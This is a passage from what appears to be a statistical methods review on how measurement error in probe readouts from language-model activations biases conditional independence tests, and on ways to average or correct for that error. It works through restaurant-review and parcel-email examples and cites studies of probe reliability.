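Agreement between the repeats again overstates their reliability. In this example, two repeats correlate at 0.86. A researcher who takes 0.86 as the reliability of a single repeat will predict a reliability of 0.96 for the average of four, but the true value is 0.89.

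*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies the Spearman–Brown formula to five language models that act as judges and calls the result an upper bound because the judges are not interchangeable. But if the judges' errors are uncorrelated, applying the formula to the average pairwise correlation never overstates the reliability of their averaged standardised scores, even when the judges differ in quality. Shared errors are the greater concern because they raise the correlations between judges and can therefore inflate the estimate.

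The error that repeated extractions share can be very large. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* averaged up to 30 numerical estimates from the same model. Averaging 30 reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected if the model's errors had averaged zero on each question. Based on the correlation between errors, 30 estimates from one model were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones, and 30 from different models would be equivalent to 1.65. Letting copies of a model debate reduced their disagreement by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. These figures are for written answers, and a probe's errors may be less strongly correlated.

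### Repeated runs, seeds and training splits

Averaging repeated extractions of the same activations does almost nothing to reduce measurement error. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a probe to detect hallucinations from the activations of a model that reads the text. It extracted the same activations on different hardware, and the probe's scores correlated at 1.00000. This agrees with Khatri's finding that rounding rarely changes a probe's classification of a fixed text.

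Averaging over seeds helps only if the seed affects the trained probe. A regularised logistic regression has a single best solution, so training it again on the same data gives the same probe. Small neural networks vary with the seed. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) trained such networks on a fixed image model to recognise unfamiliar images. Across 15 seeds, the share of unfamiliar images that they wrongly accepted ranged from 21% to 28%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. Averaging the scores of five networks reduced the standard deviation to 0.5, and averaging twelve brought it below 0.2. The error rate also fell, but it levelled off at around 19% after about five networks, evidently because the remaining errors were common to all seeds.

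A researcher does not have to vary every source of randomness. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that varying either the starting weights or the order of the training data gave most of the benefit of averaging whole language models. Varying the data order helped slightly more.

Training on different splits of the labelled data reveals sampling error, which can be considerable. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, probe directions trained on resampled data had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.74–0.80 with the original direction in the early layers. For a linear probe, averaging over splits removes little of this error. A probe trained on a quarter of the labels has roughly four times the sampling variance of one trained on all of them, so averaging four such probes only brings the variance back to about that of the single probe. Averaging over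 resamples of the full set gives a probe close to the original one. Adding new labels reduces the error more, although disjoint splits still help the researcher estimate its size.

Repeated extractions of different variables should also come from separate runs. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) computed two measures of how hard images were for a network to learn. They found that the errors in the two measures had a correlation of 0.28 when both measures came from the same training run. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation between two measures by 0.15. If one network produces the readouts for food, service and mood, the researcher can avoid this by taking each readout from a different run.

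### Prompts and tokens

Rewording the prompt changes the results more than retraining does, so averaging over wordings can remove more error. Li and Ni tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions with 32 prompts that varied the instructions, the order of the options and the number of solved examples. With one prompt, the measured difficulty of a question for a given model had a reliability of at most 0.65. On three of the four benchmarks, whenever a single prompt gave a reliability of at least 0.2, the average over all 32 prompts had a reliability of at least 0.91.

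The target variable for these reliabilities is the average over prompts, which makes sense only if the prompts measure the same thing. Li and Ni propose a rule for deciding this before the analysis. A researcher should average over a feature of the set-up if any version of it could stand in for another, but should report the versions separately if the name of the result specifies the version, as in "two-shot accuracy". In their comparison of two small models, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples but trailed by 16.6 points with two. The average put Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hid the reversal.

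The same can happen with a mood probe if half of the wordings elicit cheerfulness and half elicit calmness, because the average then measures a mixture. If the two moods are unrelated and equally variable, the mixture has a reliability of 0.5 as a measure of cheerfulness, even when each wording works perfectly.

Averaging over tokens works well when the target has a single value for the whole text. In *Grounding Probes*, averaging the activations of all response tokens before applying the probe beat using a single token in all 28 combinations of layer and model, and the smallest gain in AUC was 0.070. For a linear probe, averaging the activations is equivalent to averaging the scores. One of the baselines in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is a linear probe that averages the scores.

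A diner's mood may affect a whole review, but their opinion of the food usually appears in only part of it. Suppose the food probe responds to whatever opinion the current sentence expresses, and a third of the tokens are about food and the rest about service. If X is the food opinion and Y is the service opinion, the average over all tokens is X/3 + 2Y/3. If the two opinions are independent and equally variable, this average has a correlation of 0.89 with the service opinion and only 0.45 with the food opinion. Averaging only the tokens about food avoids mixing in the service opinion.

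### Layers

Neighbouring layers of a language model have much the same errors, because each layer adds only a small change to the activations from the layer before. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained a separate hallucination probe on each layer of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then averaged the predictions from the five layers that scored best in cross-validation on the training data. Across nine combinations of model and data set, this always beat the best single layer, but only by 0.0004 to 0.0086 in AUC. The mean AUCs were:

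| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Average of all layers | 0.944 |
| Best single layer, chosen afterwards | 0.952 |
| Average of five selected layers | 0.954 |

If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, the rise from 0.952 to 0.954 means that the variance within each class fell by about 2%. Averaging five equally good probes with independent errors would reduce it by 80%. The main benefit of averaging is therefore that the researcher does not have to know the best layer in advance. Including every layer gives a worse result because it adds weak readouts.

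*Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* reports much larger gains, with AUC up by 29% and 78% on two deception tests where single-layer probes failed. Gains this large probably come more from combining information held in different layers than from cancelling noise.

### Matching features across runs

Sparse-autoencoder features come in an arbitrary order, so feature 17 in one run need not correspond to feature 17 in another. If feature 17 measures mood perfectly in one run but is unrelated to mood in three others, the average of the four has a reliability of 0.25.

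The usual solution is to match features by the similarity of their vectors. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues matched each feature to the most similar one in the other run, even if two features then shared a match. The two rules selected almost the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1. Features with similar vectors may still have different effects, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the model's output. Features with no counterpart, which are common in large autoencoders, cannot be averaged.

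Embeddings from separately trained networks have the same problem. Li and Ni trained an image classifier with three seeds and correlated each dimension of its embedding across the seeds. The average correlation was 0.003. They then used half of the images to find the rotation that best aligned the embeddings, and the correlation on the other half rose to 0.813. Distances between the embeddings of pairs of images, which rotation does not change, had a correlation of 0.823 across seeds without alignment. A kernel test with a Gaussian kernel uses only these distances, so it can compare embeddings within each run without aligning them, but averaging embeddings across runs still requires alignment.

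### Averaging or concatenating

A researcher can condition on all k readouts together instead of averaging them. If the errors are normal with equal variances and equal correlations, this gives no advantage, because the average already contains all the information in the readouts about mood. The extra variables also make the regressions harder to estimate.

Concatenation helps when the readouts differ in quality, because the regressions can give more weight to the better ones. For the readouts with error variances of 0.25 and 1, the false partial correlation is 0.16 given the better readout alone, 0.19 given the average and 0.14 given both separately. Concatenation can also remove an error that the readouts share in different amounts. If one readout is Z + S and another is Z + 2S, doubling the first and subtracting the second gives Z, while averaging them gives Z + 1.5S.

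In a linear test with 1,000 reviews, a few extra conditioning variables do almost no harm. They do more harm in kernel tests, which become less reliable as the conditioning set gains dimensions. Simnacher and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which adding embeddings reduced both false positives and power. For a kernel test, a weighted average with weights chosen on a validation set is a reasonable compromise.

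The published comparisons measure the accuracy of probes, not the performance of independence tests, and the differences they report are small. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) compared four ways of combining layers in image-generation models, including averaging and concatenation. The best method varied between models, and the differences were marginal. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), a linear probe trained on three adjacent layers concatenated together had a mean AUC of 0.956, compared with 0.964 for a probe trained on one layer.

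### Repeats or new inputs

When the aim is power and Z is exact, repeats of X̂ or Ŷ compete with new reviews for the same budget. For a weak dependence, power depends on the number of reviews multiplied by the reliability of each readout. If a new review costs a, each readout of it costs b, and the researcher repeats only one of the two readouts, the best number of repeats is

k = √((a/b) · (1 − λ)/λ).

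The food readout in the earlier example had a reliability of 0.54 among diners in the same mood. If a new review costs 20 times as much as a readout, the best k is about 4. If they cost the same, the best k is about 1, so the money is better spent on new reviews than on repeated readouts.

In *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?*, Opocher (2026) studied a similar choice in a programme of cash grants to small businesses in rural India. The original study averaged five people's assessments of each entrepreneur's skill. Opocher estimates that, with a limited budget, collecting two assessments per entrepreneur and enrolling more entrepreneurs would be better.

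That advice can be harmful when Z is noisy, because adding reviews then makes false positives more likely. Suppose a researcher can collect at most 4,000 mood readouts, their errors are independent, and nothing else limits the study. The table shows the false positive rate when the opinions are independent given mood, and the power when their true partial correlation is 0.2.

| Reviews | Mood readouts per review | False positive rate | Power |
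|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | about 100% | about 100% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 39% | about 100% |
| 500 | 8 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 250 | 16 | 6% | 92% |
| 100 | 40 | 5% | 53% |

Using 250 reviews is a good compromise here, but if the errors of the repeated extractions have a correlation of 0.3, the false positive rate at that sample size is about 20%.

When all three readouts are noisy, the first one to repeat and average should be mood (Z), the variable being conditioned on. If each readout has a reliability of 0.8, the false partial correlation is 0.11. Averaging four readouts of mood lowers it to 0.04, which gives a false positive rate of about 21% with 1,000 reviews. Averaging four readouts of each opinion instead raises it to 0.15, because noise in the opinion readouts then attenuates the false dependence less, and the false positive rate is over 99% with the same number of reviews.

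## Correcting a test for a known or bounded error

The readouts of food, service and mood are not enough to determine how much error the mood readout contains. In the running example, where the mood readout has a reliability of 0.8, the same covariances would arise if the two opinions were independent given mood and the mood readout had an error variance of 0.25, or if the mood readout had no error and the opinions had a partial correlation of 0.16. A correction therefore needs further information. The methods below are ordered from those that require exact knowledge of the error to those that require only assumptions about the causal graph or the shapes of the distributions.

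### Known error variance

Because independent error changes a readout's variance but not its covariances, a researcher who knows the error variance can subtract it from the variance of the mood readout and recompute the partial correlation. In the running example with error only in mood, the mood readout has a variance of 1.25 and a covariance of 0.7 with each opinion, and the opinions have a covariance of 0.49. The covariance that remains after mood is

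0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7 / (1.25 − 0.25) = 0,

compared with 0.098 if the researcher divides by 1.25. Independent errors in the two opinion readouts do not affect this covariance, so the test needs no correction for them.

Judea Pearl gives an equivalent procedure in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*. Ordinary regression of the food opinion X on the mood readout Ẑ gives a slope of 0.56 instead of the true 0.7, so the residual still contains 0.14Z, where Z is the actual mood. Dividing the covariance of X and Ẑ by the corrected variance gives the true slope. The new residual, X − 0.7Ẑ, contains no mood, and the researcher tests whether it correlates with the service opinion.

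The new residual contains the mood readout's error, multiplied by −0.7. This error is unrelated to the service opinion and causes no bias, but it makes the estimate vary more between samples. For normal variables, the standard error of the corrected partial correlation is about 1.26/√n in this example, compared with 1/√n when mood is exact. A researcher who corrects the estimate but keeps the ordinary threshold will falsely reject about 12% of the time instead of 5%. If the mood readout has a reliability of 0.5, the standard error is 2.2/√n and the false positive rate is about 37%. *Anchored Causal Inference in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2019) derives test statistics for corrected partial correlations, and their form depends on the error model. Resampling the reviews and repeating the whole correction each time is a simpler way to get correct error bars.

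The correction is only as good as the assumed reliability:

| Assumed reliability of mood readout (true value 0.8) | Corrected partial correlation (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no correction) | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.16 |
| 0.6 | −0.47 |

Assuming too much error does more harm than assuming too little. Here, the data rule out any assumed reliability below about 0.53, because it would give a partial correlation below −1.

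The error bars should also include uncertainty about the reliability. The earlier validation set of 200 diners gave a reliability of 0.64, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.71. If the true reliability is 0.64 and the opinions are independent given mood, correcting with 0.55 gives a partial correlation of about −0.2, and correcting with 0.71 gives about 0.1. More unlabelled reviews would not narrow this range. *Measurement Error-Robust Causal Inference via Constructed Instrumental Variables* (2024) estimates the error variance from the main data instead, but the usual normal approximation for that estimate fails if the variable has no error.

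Probe readouts often violate the assumption of independent errors. If all three readouts have a reliability of 0.8 and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the uncorrected partial correlation is 0.11, and subtracting the mood readout's error variance changes it to −0.05. A researcher who knows the covariances between the errors can subtract those too, but estimating them requires the true values of the targets on a validation set.

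An error variance estimated from repeated readouts leaves out any error the readouts share. If the errors of the mood readouts correlate at 0.3, subtracting this estimate leaves a partial correlation of 0.06, the same as would remain after averaging an unlimited number of readouts.

The same subtraction works for several noisy conditioning variables at once. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) describes the error with a covariance matrix, in which exactly measured variables have an error variance of zero. For an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, the researcher would need to know tens of thousands of error covariances, which is rarely realistic.

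### Simulation-extrapolation

The subtraction above corrects a covariance, and many tests use other statistics. Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), which John Cook and Leonard Stefanski introduced in 1994, works with any statistic a researcher can compute. It also requires a known error variance, σ². The researcher adds artificial noise to the readout, observes how the statistic changes, and extends the trend back to zero error:

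1. Choose several amounts of extra noise, s, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
2. For each amount, add random noise with variance sσ² to every readout and recompute the statistic. Repeat this many times and average the results. The total error variance is now (1 + s)σ².
3. Fit a curve to the averages as a function of s.
4. Read the curve at s = −1, where the total error variance is zero.

In the running example with a mood readout of reliability 0.8, the partial correlations are:

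| Extra noise, s | Total error variance | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

A straight line fitted to these five points gives 0.11 at s = −1, and a quadratic gives 0.05. Both are above the true value of zero because the partial correlation falls faster as the error shrinks. A curve of the form a + b/(c + s) fits this example exactly and gives zero.

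*Measurement Error in Nutritional Epidemiology* (2020) favors quadratic over linear extrapolation and notes that SIMEX is exact in large samples if the extrapolation curve has the right form and the error variance is known. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026) also uses a quadratic, and one version of its method extrapolates each point of a fitted curve separately. Nobody knows the right form for a kernel test, so SIMEX will probably reduce the bias without removing it. It makes more sense to extrapolate the test statistic than the p-value, and to find the error bars by resampling.

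SIMEX, like the subtraction, depends on having the right error variance. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) recommends estimating a separate error variance for each repeated measurement where possible. Errors in several variables are a further problem. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) found very little work on that case and describes it as unclear how far the artificial noise must reproduce the covariances between the real errors. For three probes on the same activations, adding independent noise to each readout would simulate the wrong kind of error.

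### Known confusion matrix

When the probed variable is categorical, the researcher needs the probe's confusion matrix instead of an error variance. Pearl's adjustment, adapted from work by Sander Greenland and Timothy Lash, multiplies the observed frequencies by the inverse of that matrix. This recovers the joint distribution of the two opinions and the true mood, but not the mood on any particular evening.

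Take the earlier mood probe, which outputs "good" on 90% of good evenings and 20% of bad ones. Half of all evenings are good, and each opinion independently matches the mood 80% of the time. For any combination of opinions, let G and B be the numbers of reviews with the readouts "good" and "bad". The number of reviews from good evenings is then

(0.8 G − 0.2 B) / 0.7,

where 0.7 is 0.9 − 0.2, and the rest are from bad evenings. The table shows the expected counts in 1,000 reviews.

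| Food opinion | Service opinion | Readout "good" | Readout "bad" | Mood good, reconstructed | Mood bad, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 292 | 48 | 320 | 20 |
| Good | Bad | 88 | 72 | 80 | 80 |
| Bad | Good | 88 | 72 | 80 | 80 |
| Bad | Bad | 82 | 258 | 20 | 320 |

Among reviews whose readout is "good", the odds of a good service opinion are 3.1 times as high when the food opinion is good as when it is bad. Among reconstructed good evenings, the same odds ratio is (320 × 20)/(80 × 80) = 1, so the two opinions are independent.

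The reconstructed counts are less precise than real ones. The count of 20 good evenings with two bad opinions has a standard error of about 11, compared with about 4.5 if the diners had recorded their moods. A standard test that treated the reconstructed counts as ordinary counts would therefore reject too often. If the probe were equally likely to output "good" on good and bad evenings, the divisor would be zero, so reconstruction would be impossible.

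A wrong confusion matrix gives a wrong answer at any sample size. If the researcher assumes the probe outputs "good" on only 10% of bad evenings, the odds ratio on good evenings is 2.4. If the researcher assumes 25%, the count of 20 becomes −5. An impossible count like this shows that the matrix and the data conflict, though it can also occur by chance in a small sample.

This method allows nonlinear relationships and non-normal errors, but it assumes that the readout depends only on the mood. A mood probe that also responds to praise for the food violates that assumption. Pearl shows that the adjustment still works with a separate confusion matrix for each combination of opinions. But only 2% of the reviews pair a good evening with two bad opinions, so a validation set of 200 reviews would contain about four of them.

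Pearl also explains why researchers should estimate the probability of each readout given the mood, rather than the probability of each mood given the readout. The first set of probabilities describes how the probe works and is more likely to stay the same in a new set of reviews. The probability that an evening was good given the readout "good" changes whenever the share of good evenings changes.

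### An upper limit on the error

A researcher may know only that the error is below some limit. Blom, Klimovskaia and colleagues (2018), in *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery*, compute the partial correlation for every error variance from zero up to the limit. They also assume that every real conditional dependence has a partial correlation of at least some value λ, in either direction. The test then has three possible answers:

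- *dependent*, if the smallest absolute partial correlation in the range is above λ
- *independent*, if the largest is below λ
- *unknown* otherwise

Suppose the mood readout has a reliability of 0.8, the researcher knows only that its reliability is at least 0.8, and λ is 0.1. In the plain fork, the possible partial correlations run from 0 to 0.16, so the test returns "unknown". With a positive direct effect, they run from 0.30 to 0.41, so it returns "dependent". With a negative direct effect, the uncorrected value is −0.09 and the true value is −0.30. The test returns "unknown", but one that only compared the uncorrected value with 0.1 would wrongly report independence. In the plain fork, the test can return "independent" only if the reliability is above about 0.88.

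Blom and colleagues also derive an upper limit from the data. It requires four readouts that are related only through a single hidden variable. In that case their covariances satisfy the *tetrad* conditions,

C₁₂C₃₄ = C₁₃C₂₄ = C₁₄C₂₃,

and the error variance of readout 2 is at most C₂₂ − C₁₂C₂₃/C₁₃. Suppose diners also have an opinion of the music, which depends on mood in the same way as the other two opinions, and all four readouts have an error variance of 0.25. For the mood readout, the formula gives 1.25 − 1.00 = 0.25, which is exact. For the food readout, it gives 1.25 − 0.49 = 0.76, because the formula cannot distinguish measurement error from the part of the food opinion that has nothing to do with mood.

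It would be circular to set a limit on the error variance from the food, service and mood readouts and then use the same readouts to test food against service given mood, because the limit is the error variance that makes the partial correlation between food and service zero. Blom and colleagues instead assume that all variables have the same error variance and apply a limit from one set of four variables to all the others. However, probes for different targets seldom have equal error variances. A safer limit comes from the lower end of a confidence interval for the mood probe's reliability, estimated on a validation set.

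In simulations with 2,000 models and 10,000 observations each, the correction made the test much less likely to report dependence between conditionally independent variables, and slightly less likely to make the opposite mistake. Part of this gain arose because the corrected test could return "unknown", which did not count as a mistake and became more common as measurement error grew. In another 200 simulations, with 15 variables, the researchers had to derive the limit on measurement error from the data. They found no limit in 39 runs and a wrong one in 3, and the correction significantly increased the share of reported causal relations that were correct.

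They then applied the method to measurements of signalling proteins in human kidney cells, with about 10,000 cells in each experimental condition. Their limit was 0.14, less than 10% of the variance of the proteins with strong signals. They compared the results with experiments that had raised the level of one protein at a time. Both the corrected test and an ordinary significance test identified causal pairs better than random guessing, while a fixed threshold on uncorrected partial correlations did not. The differences between the three methods were not significant, so the protein data do not show that the correction helps.

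When the conditioning variable is a text, the corresponding limit concerns the information that its embedding discards. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) treats this information as an omitted variable. Let R²_X be the share of the variance in X remaining after the embedding that the discarded information explains, and define R²_Y in the same way. If X and Y are independent given the text, the correlation between their residuals is at most

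√(R²_X · R²_Y).

The same formula applies to a noisy readout. For the mood readout of reliability 0.8, both shares are 0.16. The false partial correlation of 0.16 equals the limit because the same missing information affects both opinions. The correlation is smaller if the readout discards different information about X than about Y.

Under this limit, even a little omitted information could explain a significant result in a large sample. Simnacher and colleagues' smallest statistic for real summaries was 3.5, for gender. If the test computed it from half of the 51,000 speeches, the residual correlation was about 0.022. Discarded information that explained 2.2% of the remaining variance in each of the two tested variables could produce that correlation. The researcher has to judge whether shares of that size are plausible, because they can't be estimated from the data.

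### Several readouts of each target

With two readouts of mood whose errors are independent, a researcher does not need to know the error variance. If the opinions are independent given mood, mood is the only source of covariance among the four readouts, and one of the tetrad conditions becomes

Cov(X̂, Ŷ) = Cov(X̂, Ẑ₂) · Cov(Ẑ₁, Ŷ) / Cov(Ẑ₁, Ẑ₂).

Pearl also gives this test, but his report prints it with two of the covariances swapped. The test does not use the variances of the readouts, which contain the errors. In the running example, both sides equal 0.49 whatever the reliabilities. With two mood readouts of reliability 0.8, the resulting partial correlation has a standard error of about 1.24/√n, so a second readout helps about as much as knowing the error variance of the first.

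The condition is also a *rank constraint*. Arrange the covariances in a table with X̂ and Ẑ₁ as rows and Ŷ and Ẑ₂ as columns:

| | Ŷ | Ẑ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X̂ | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Ẑ₁ | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The first row is 0.7 times the second, so the table has rank 1. A direct effect between the opinions would change the top left entry and raise the rank to 2. With m conditioning variables and two readouts of each, the corresponding table has rank at most m if X and Y are conditionally independent.

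Latent-variable models extend this idea to more readouts and unequal reliabilities. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) combines several indicators of each hidden variable into a score, uses flexible regressions to remove the influence of observed covariates, and subtracts the error covariance of the scores. It assumes a correct model of which indicator measures which variable, and it warns that the correction can fail when indicators share a method of measurement. Probes that read the same activations share a method of measurement, so the correction may fail for them.

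When mood is categorical, a researcher with two readouts of it can test for dependence without knowing the confusion matrix. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) develops such a test. If mood is either good or bad, the researcher divides the reviews into four groups by the food opinion and the second mood readout, then finds how often the first mood readout is "good" and how often the service opinion is good in each group. If service depends on the food opinion and the second readout only through mood, both frequencies change linearly with the share of reviews in the group that have good mood. Plotting one frequency against the other then puts all four groups on one line, so points off the line are evidence of dependence. The slope depends on the confusion matrix, but the test only checks whether the points lie on a line.

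*Causal Discovery via Conditional Independence Testing with Proxy Variables* (2023) and *Discovering Causal Relationships using Proxy Variables under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) develop tests for continuous variables. The second paper's test with two proxies requires *completeness*, meaning that no nonzero function of the hidden variable averages to zero at every value of the observed variables. A readout that measures only the strength of a mood would fail this condition, because it gives no information about whether the mood is good or bad.

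All these methods require readouts that measure the same target but have unrelated errors. Two probes trained on the same labels with different seeds do not meet this requirement. A probe's output and a diner's own rating come closer to meeting it.

### Normal error and non-normal targets

The test in *Conditional Independent Test in the Presence of Measurement Error* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires only one readout of each target and no information about the size of the error. It assumes linear relationships, normally distributed measurement error, and targets in which every source of variation is non-normal.

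The method replaces covariances with fourth-order *cumulants*, which are statistics that describe the shape of a distribution. For two variables A and B with mean zero, the cumulant they use is

C(A, B) = E[A²B²] − E[A²] E[B²] − 2 E[AB]².

The cumulant of a sum of independent sources is the sum of their cumulants, and a normal source's cumulants above the second order are zero.

In a fork, let X = aZ + e_X and Y = bZ + e_Y, and let all three readouts contain normal error. Write κ for the fourth cumulant of Z, C(Z, Z). The only non-normal source that any two different readouts share is Z, so

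C(X̂, Ŷ) = a²b²κ, C(X̂, Ẑ) = a²κ and C(Ŷ, Ẑ) = b²κ.

The remaining entry is C(Ẑ, Ẑ) = κ, because the normal error in Ẑ adds nothing. (The paper writes this step with fourth moments, but the fourth moment of a normal error is not zero.) Therefore

C(X̂, Ŷ) · C(Ẑ, Ẑ) − C(X̂, Ẑ) · C(Ŷ, Ẑ) = a²b²κ² − a²b²κ² = 0.

The corresponding expression with covariances is not zero, because the variance of Ẑ includes the variance of the measurement error. The test checks whether the table of cumulants has rank 1, as it should when X and Y are independent given Z.

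If X also affects Y directly with strength c, the same algebra gives c²κκ_X instead of zero, where κ_X is the fourth cumulant of e_X. The test therefore cannot detect the effect if e_X is normal, and halving c reduces the signal to a quarter. Weak dependence will be hard to find, particularly because estimates of fourth-order cumulants vary greatly between samples.

The paper states its rank rule for any number of conditioning variables, but the rule can fail when they are related. Suppose X affects Z₁ and Z₂, both of these affect Y, every effect has strength 1, and every independent source has a fourth cumulant of 1. X and Y are independent given Z₁ and Z₂, so the rule predicts a rank of 2. The table is

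| | Y | Z₁ | Z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Z₁ | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Z₂ | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Its determinant is 2, so its rank is 3, and with enough data the test would wrongly report dependence. This problem does not arise with a single conditioning variable.

The simulations did not cover such cases, because the one to seven conditioning variables were independent of one another. With samples of 1,000 and 5,000, the test's false positive rate stayed close to the chosen level, although its performance declined noticeably as the conditioning set grew. The partial correlation test performed poorly throughout.

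Zhang, Chen and colleagues also used their test in a causal discovery algorithm on random graphs with 5, 10 or 15 variables and samples of 3,000 to 10,000. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of reported connections that are real with the share of real connections found. The algorithm scored 0.91 to 0.97 with their test and 0.54 to 0.70 with partial correlations. An earlier method for hidden variables scored 0.61 to 0.68. The graphs were sparse, with two neighbours per variable on average, which may explain why the problem with related conditioning variables had little effect. The data also met every assumption of the test, so these scores are a best case.

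Probes suit this method in some ways. Sentiment in reviews often clusters at the extremes, so the targets may well be non-normal. A linear probe adds up many activations, which can make its error roughly normal. A normal disturbance adds nothing to the fourth cumulants, so the method tolerates one even if all three probes share it. Non-normal error also distorts fourth cumulants less than it distorts a covariance. If the error in a mood readout of reliability 0.8 has the same distributional shape as mood, it accounts for 20% of the readout's variance but only 6% of its fourth cumulant.

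Other features of probes make them a poor fit for this method. Sarcastic or empty reviews produce occasional large errors that dominate fourth-order statistics. Cross-loading also remains a problem, because a food probe that responds to service picks up a non-normal source. The test should use a probe's score before it is converted to a probability, because that conversion is nonlinear.

### Unknown error variance

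Zhang, Gong and colleagues, whose formula gave the size of the false dependence in a fork, also studied what can be inferred from a single noisy readout per target when the error variances are unknown. They assume linear relationships, independent errors, no unmeasured common causes and unlimited data. Their results depend on the number of *leaves*, variables that do not affect any other variable in the graph. Variation specific to a leaf cannot be distinguished from measurement error, because neither affects any other readout.

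With covariances alone, the error variances of the variables that are not leaves can generally be recovered if the number of leaves among n variables is greater than

(√(8n + 1) − 1) / 2.

For n = 3, this requires more than two leaves, but the fork has only two. Adding the opinion of the music as a fourth variable gives three leaves, which is enough because the threshold for n = 4 is 2.4. With 100 variables, the condition requires at least 14 leaves. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

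Further assumptions allow the researcher to recover more of the graph:

| Assumptions | What unlimited data reveal |
|---|---|
| Enough leaves, equal error variances | The graph, except for arrows whose direction no independence test can determine, and which variables are leaves |
| Enough leaves, a condition on how the leaves' causes are separated | The graph, with the same exception |
| Non-normal variation in the targets | Groups of variables and a causal order between the groups |
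| Non-normal variation, and a distinguishing feature for each leaf | The whole graph |
| Non-normal variation, enough leaves, equal error variances | The whole graph |

Non-normality alone is not enough to identify the common cause in the running example. Each group contains one non-leaf variable and the leaves it affects only directly. In the fork, mood and both opinions are therefore in a single group, and any of the three could be the common cause. The cumulant test can do better only because it also assumes normal errors.

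Dai and colleagues recover the same groups with independence tests, which avoids a computation that often settles on a wrong solution. They look for combinations of readouts in which the targets cancel. In the running example, mood cancels in Ŷ − 0.7Ẑ, leaving only the service opinion's own variation and measurement error, so the combination is independent of X̂. If the food opinion also affected the service opinion directly and the targets were non-normal, subtracting a multiple of Ẑ from Ŷ could not make the result independent of X̂. But the same cancellation occurs if the service opinion lies between the food opinion and mood, so finding it does not distinguish X ⊥ Y | Z from X ⊥ Z | Y. They show that a similar method recovers the whole graph when every target has two readouts.

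Probe errors are seldom independent and seldom have equal variances. Zhang, Gong and colleagues checked their algorithms only on large samples. A researcher who can label a few hundred reviews will usually learn more about the error from those labels than from the shape of the readouts' distribution.

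## Checking and reading a test result

A dependence found in three columns of readouts can come from the target variables or from the probes, and the p-value alone cannot distinguish between them. Researchers can separate these causes by running the same probes and test on texts where they already know the right answer, and by deliberately altering the readouts.

Suppose an online shop receives emails about late parcels. X is how late the parcel is, Z is how angry the customer is, and Y is how strongly the customer intends to close their account. Lateness affects this intention only by making customers angry, so the variables form a chain, X → Z → Y, and lateness and intention are independent given anger. Lateness correlates 0.6 with anger and anger correlates 0.5 with intention, so lateness and intention correlate 0.30. A researcher reads all three variables with probes and tests X ⊥ Y |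 Z on 2,000 emails.

### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a pair of variables that the researcher knows to be independent given Z. Few pairs in natural text qualify, so the researcher may have to create one. For each control email, they pick an anger level, then pick a lateness and an intention, independently of each other, from the values usual at that level, and ask someone to write an email that fits. If the test is run on many such samples and rejects independence in more than 5% of them, the procedure produces too many false positives. Simnacher and colleagues' simulation, which generated the speaker's attribute artificially, was a negative control of this kind.

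Both variables in the control have to depend on Z. If either is unrelated to Z, noise in Z does not create a false dependence between them, so a control that pairs lateness with a random label would pass however inaccurate the anger probe was.

Besides the *linked* control emails, in which lateness and intention both depend on anger, the researcher can write *unlinked* ones, in which lateness and intention are unrelated to each other and to anger. These check for shared error and cross-loading, because any unconditional correlation between the two readouts must come from the probes or from writers' habits that affect both readouts.

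### Planted dependences

To check whether the test would find a dependence that exists, which a negative control does not show, the researcher writes emails in which late parcels raise the intention to leave by a known amount at every level of anger. Suppose the partial correlation in these emails is 0.20, the anger readout is exact, and the other two readouts have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 among equally angry customers. The measured partial correlation should then be about 0.20 × √0.42 ≈ 0.13. With 200 emails, the test would detect a correlation of this size only 45% of the time.

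Adding a multiple of X̂ to Ŷ is a quicker way to plant a dependence, but that dependence never passes through the probes, so this approach checks the statistical test but not the effect of measurement error. Planting a relationship that rises and falls can also show whether a kernel is too wide.

If the anger readout is noisy, the value the test returns also includes some false dependence, so the researcher should compare it with the value from the linked controls rather than with zero.

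### Adding noise to one readout at a time

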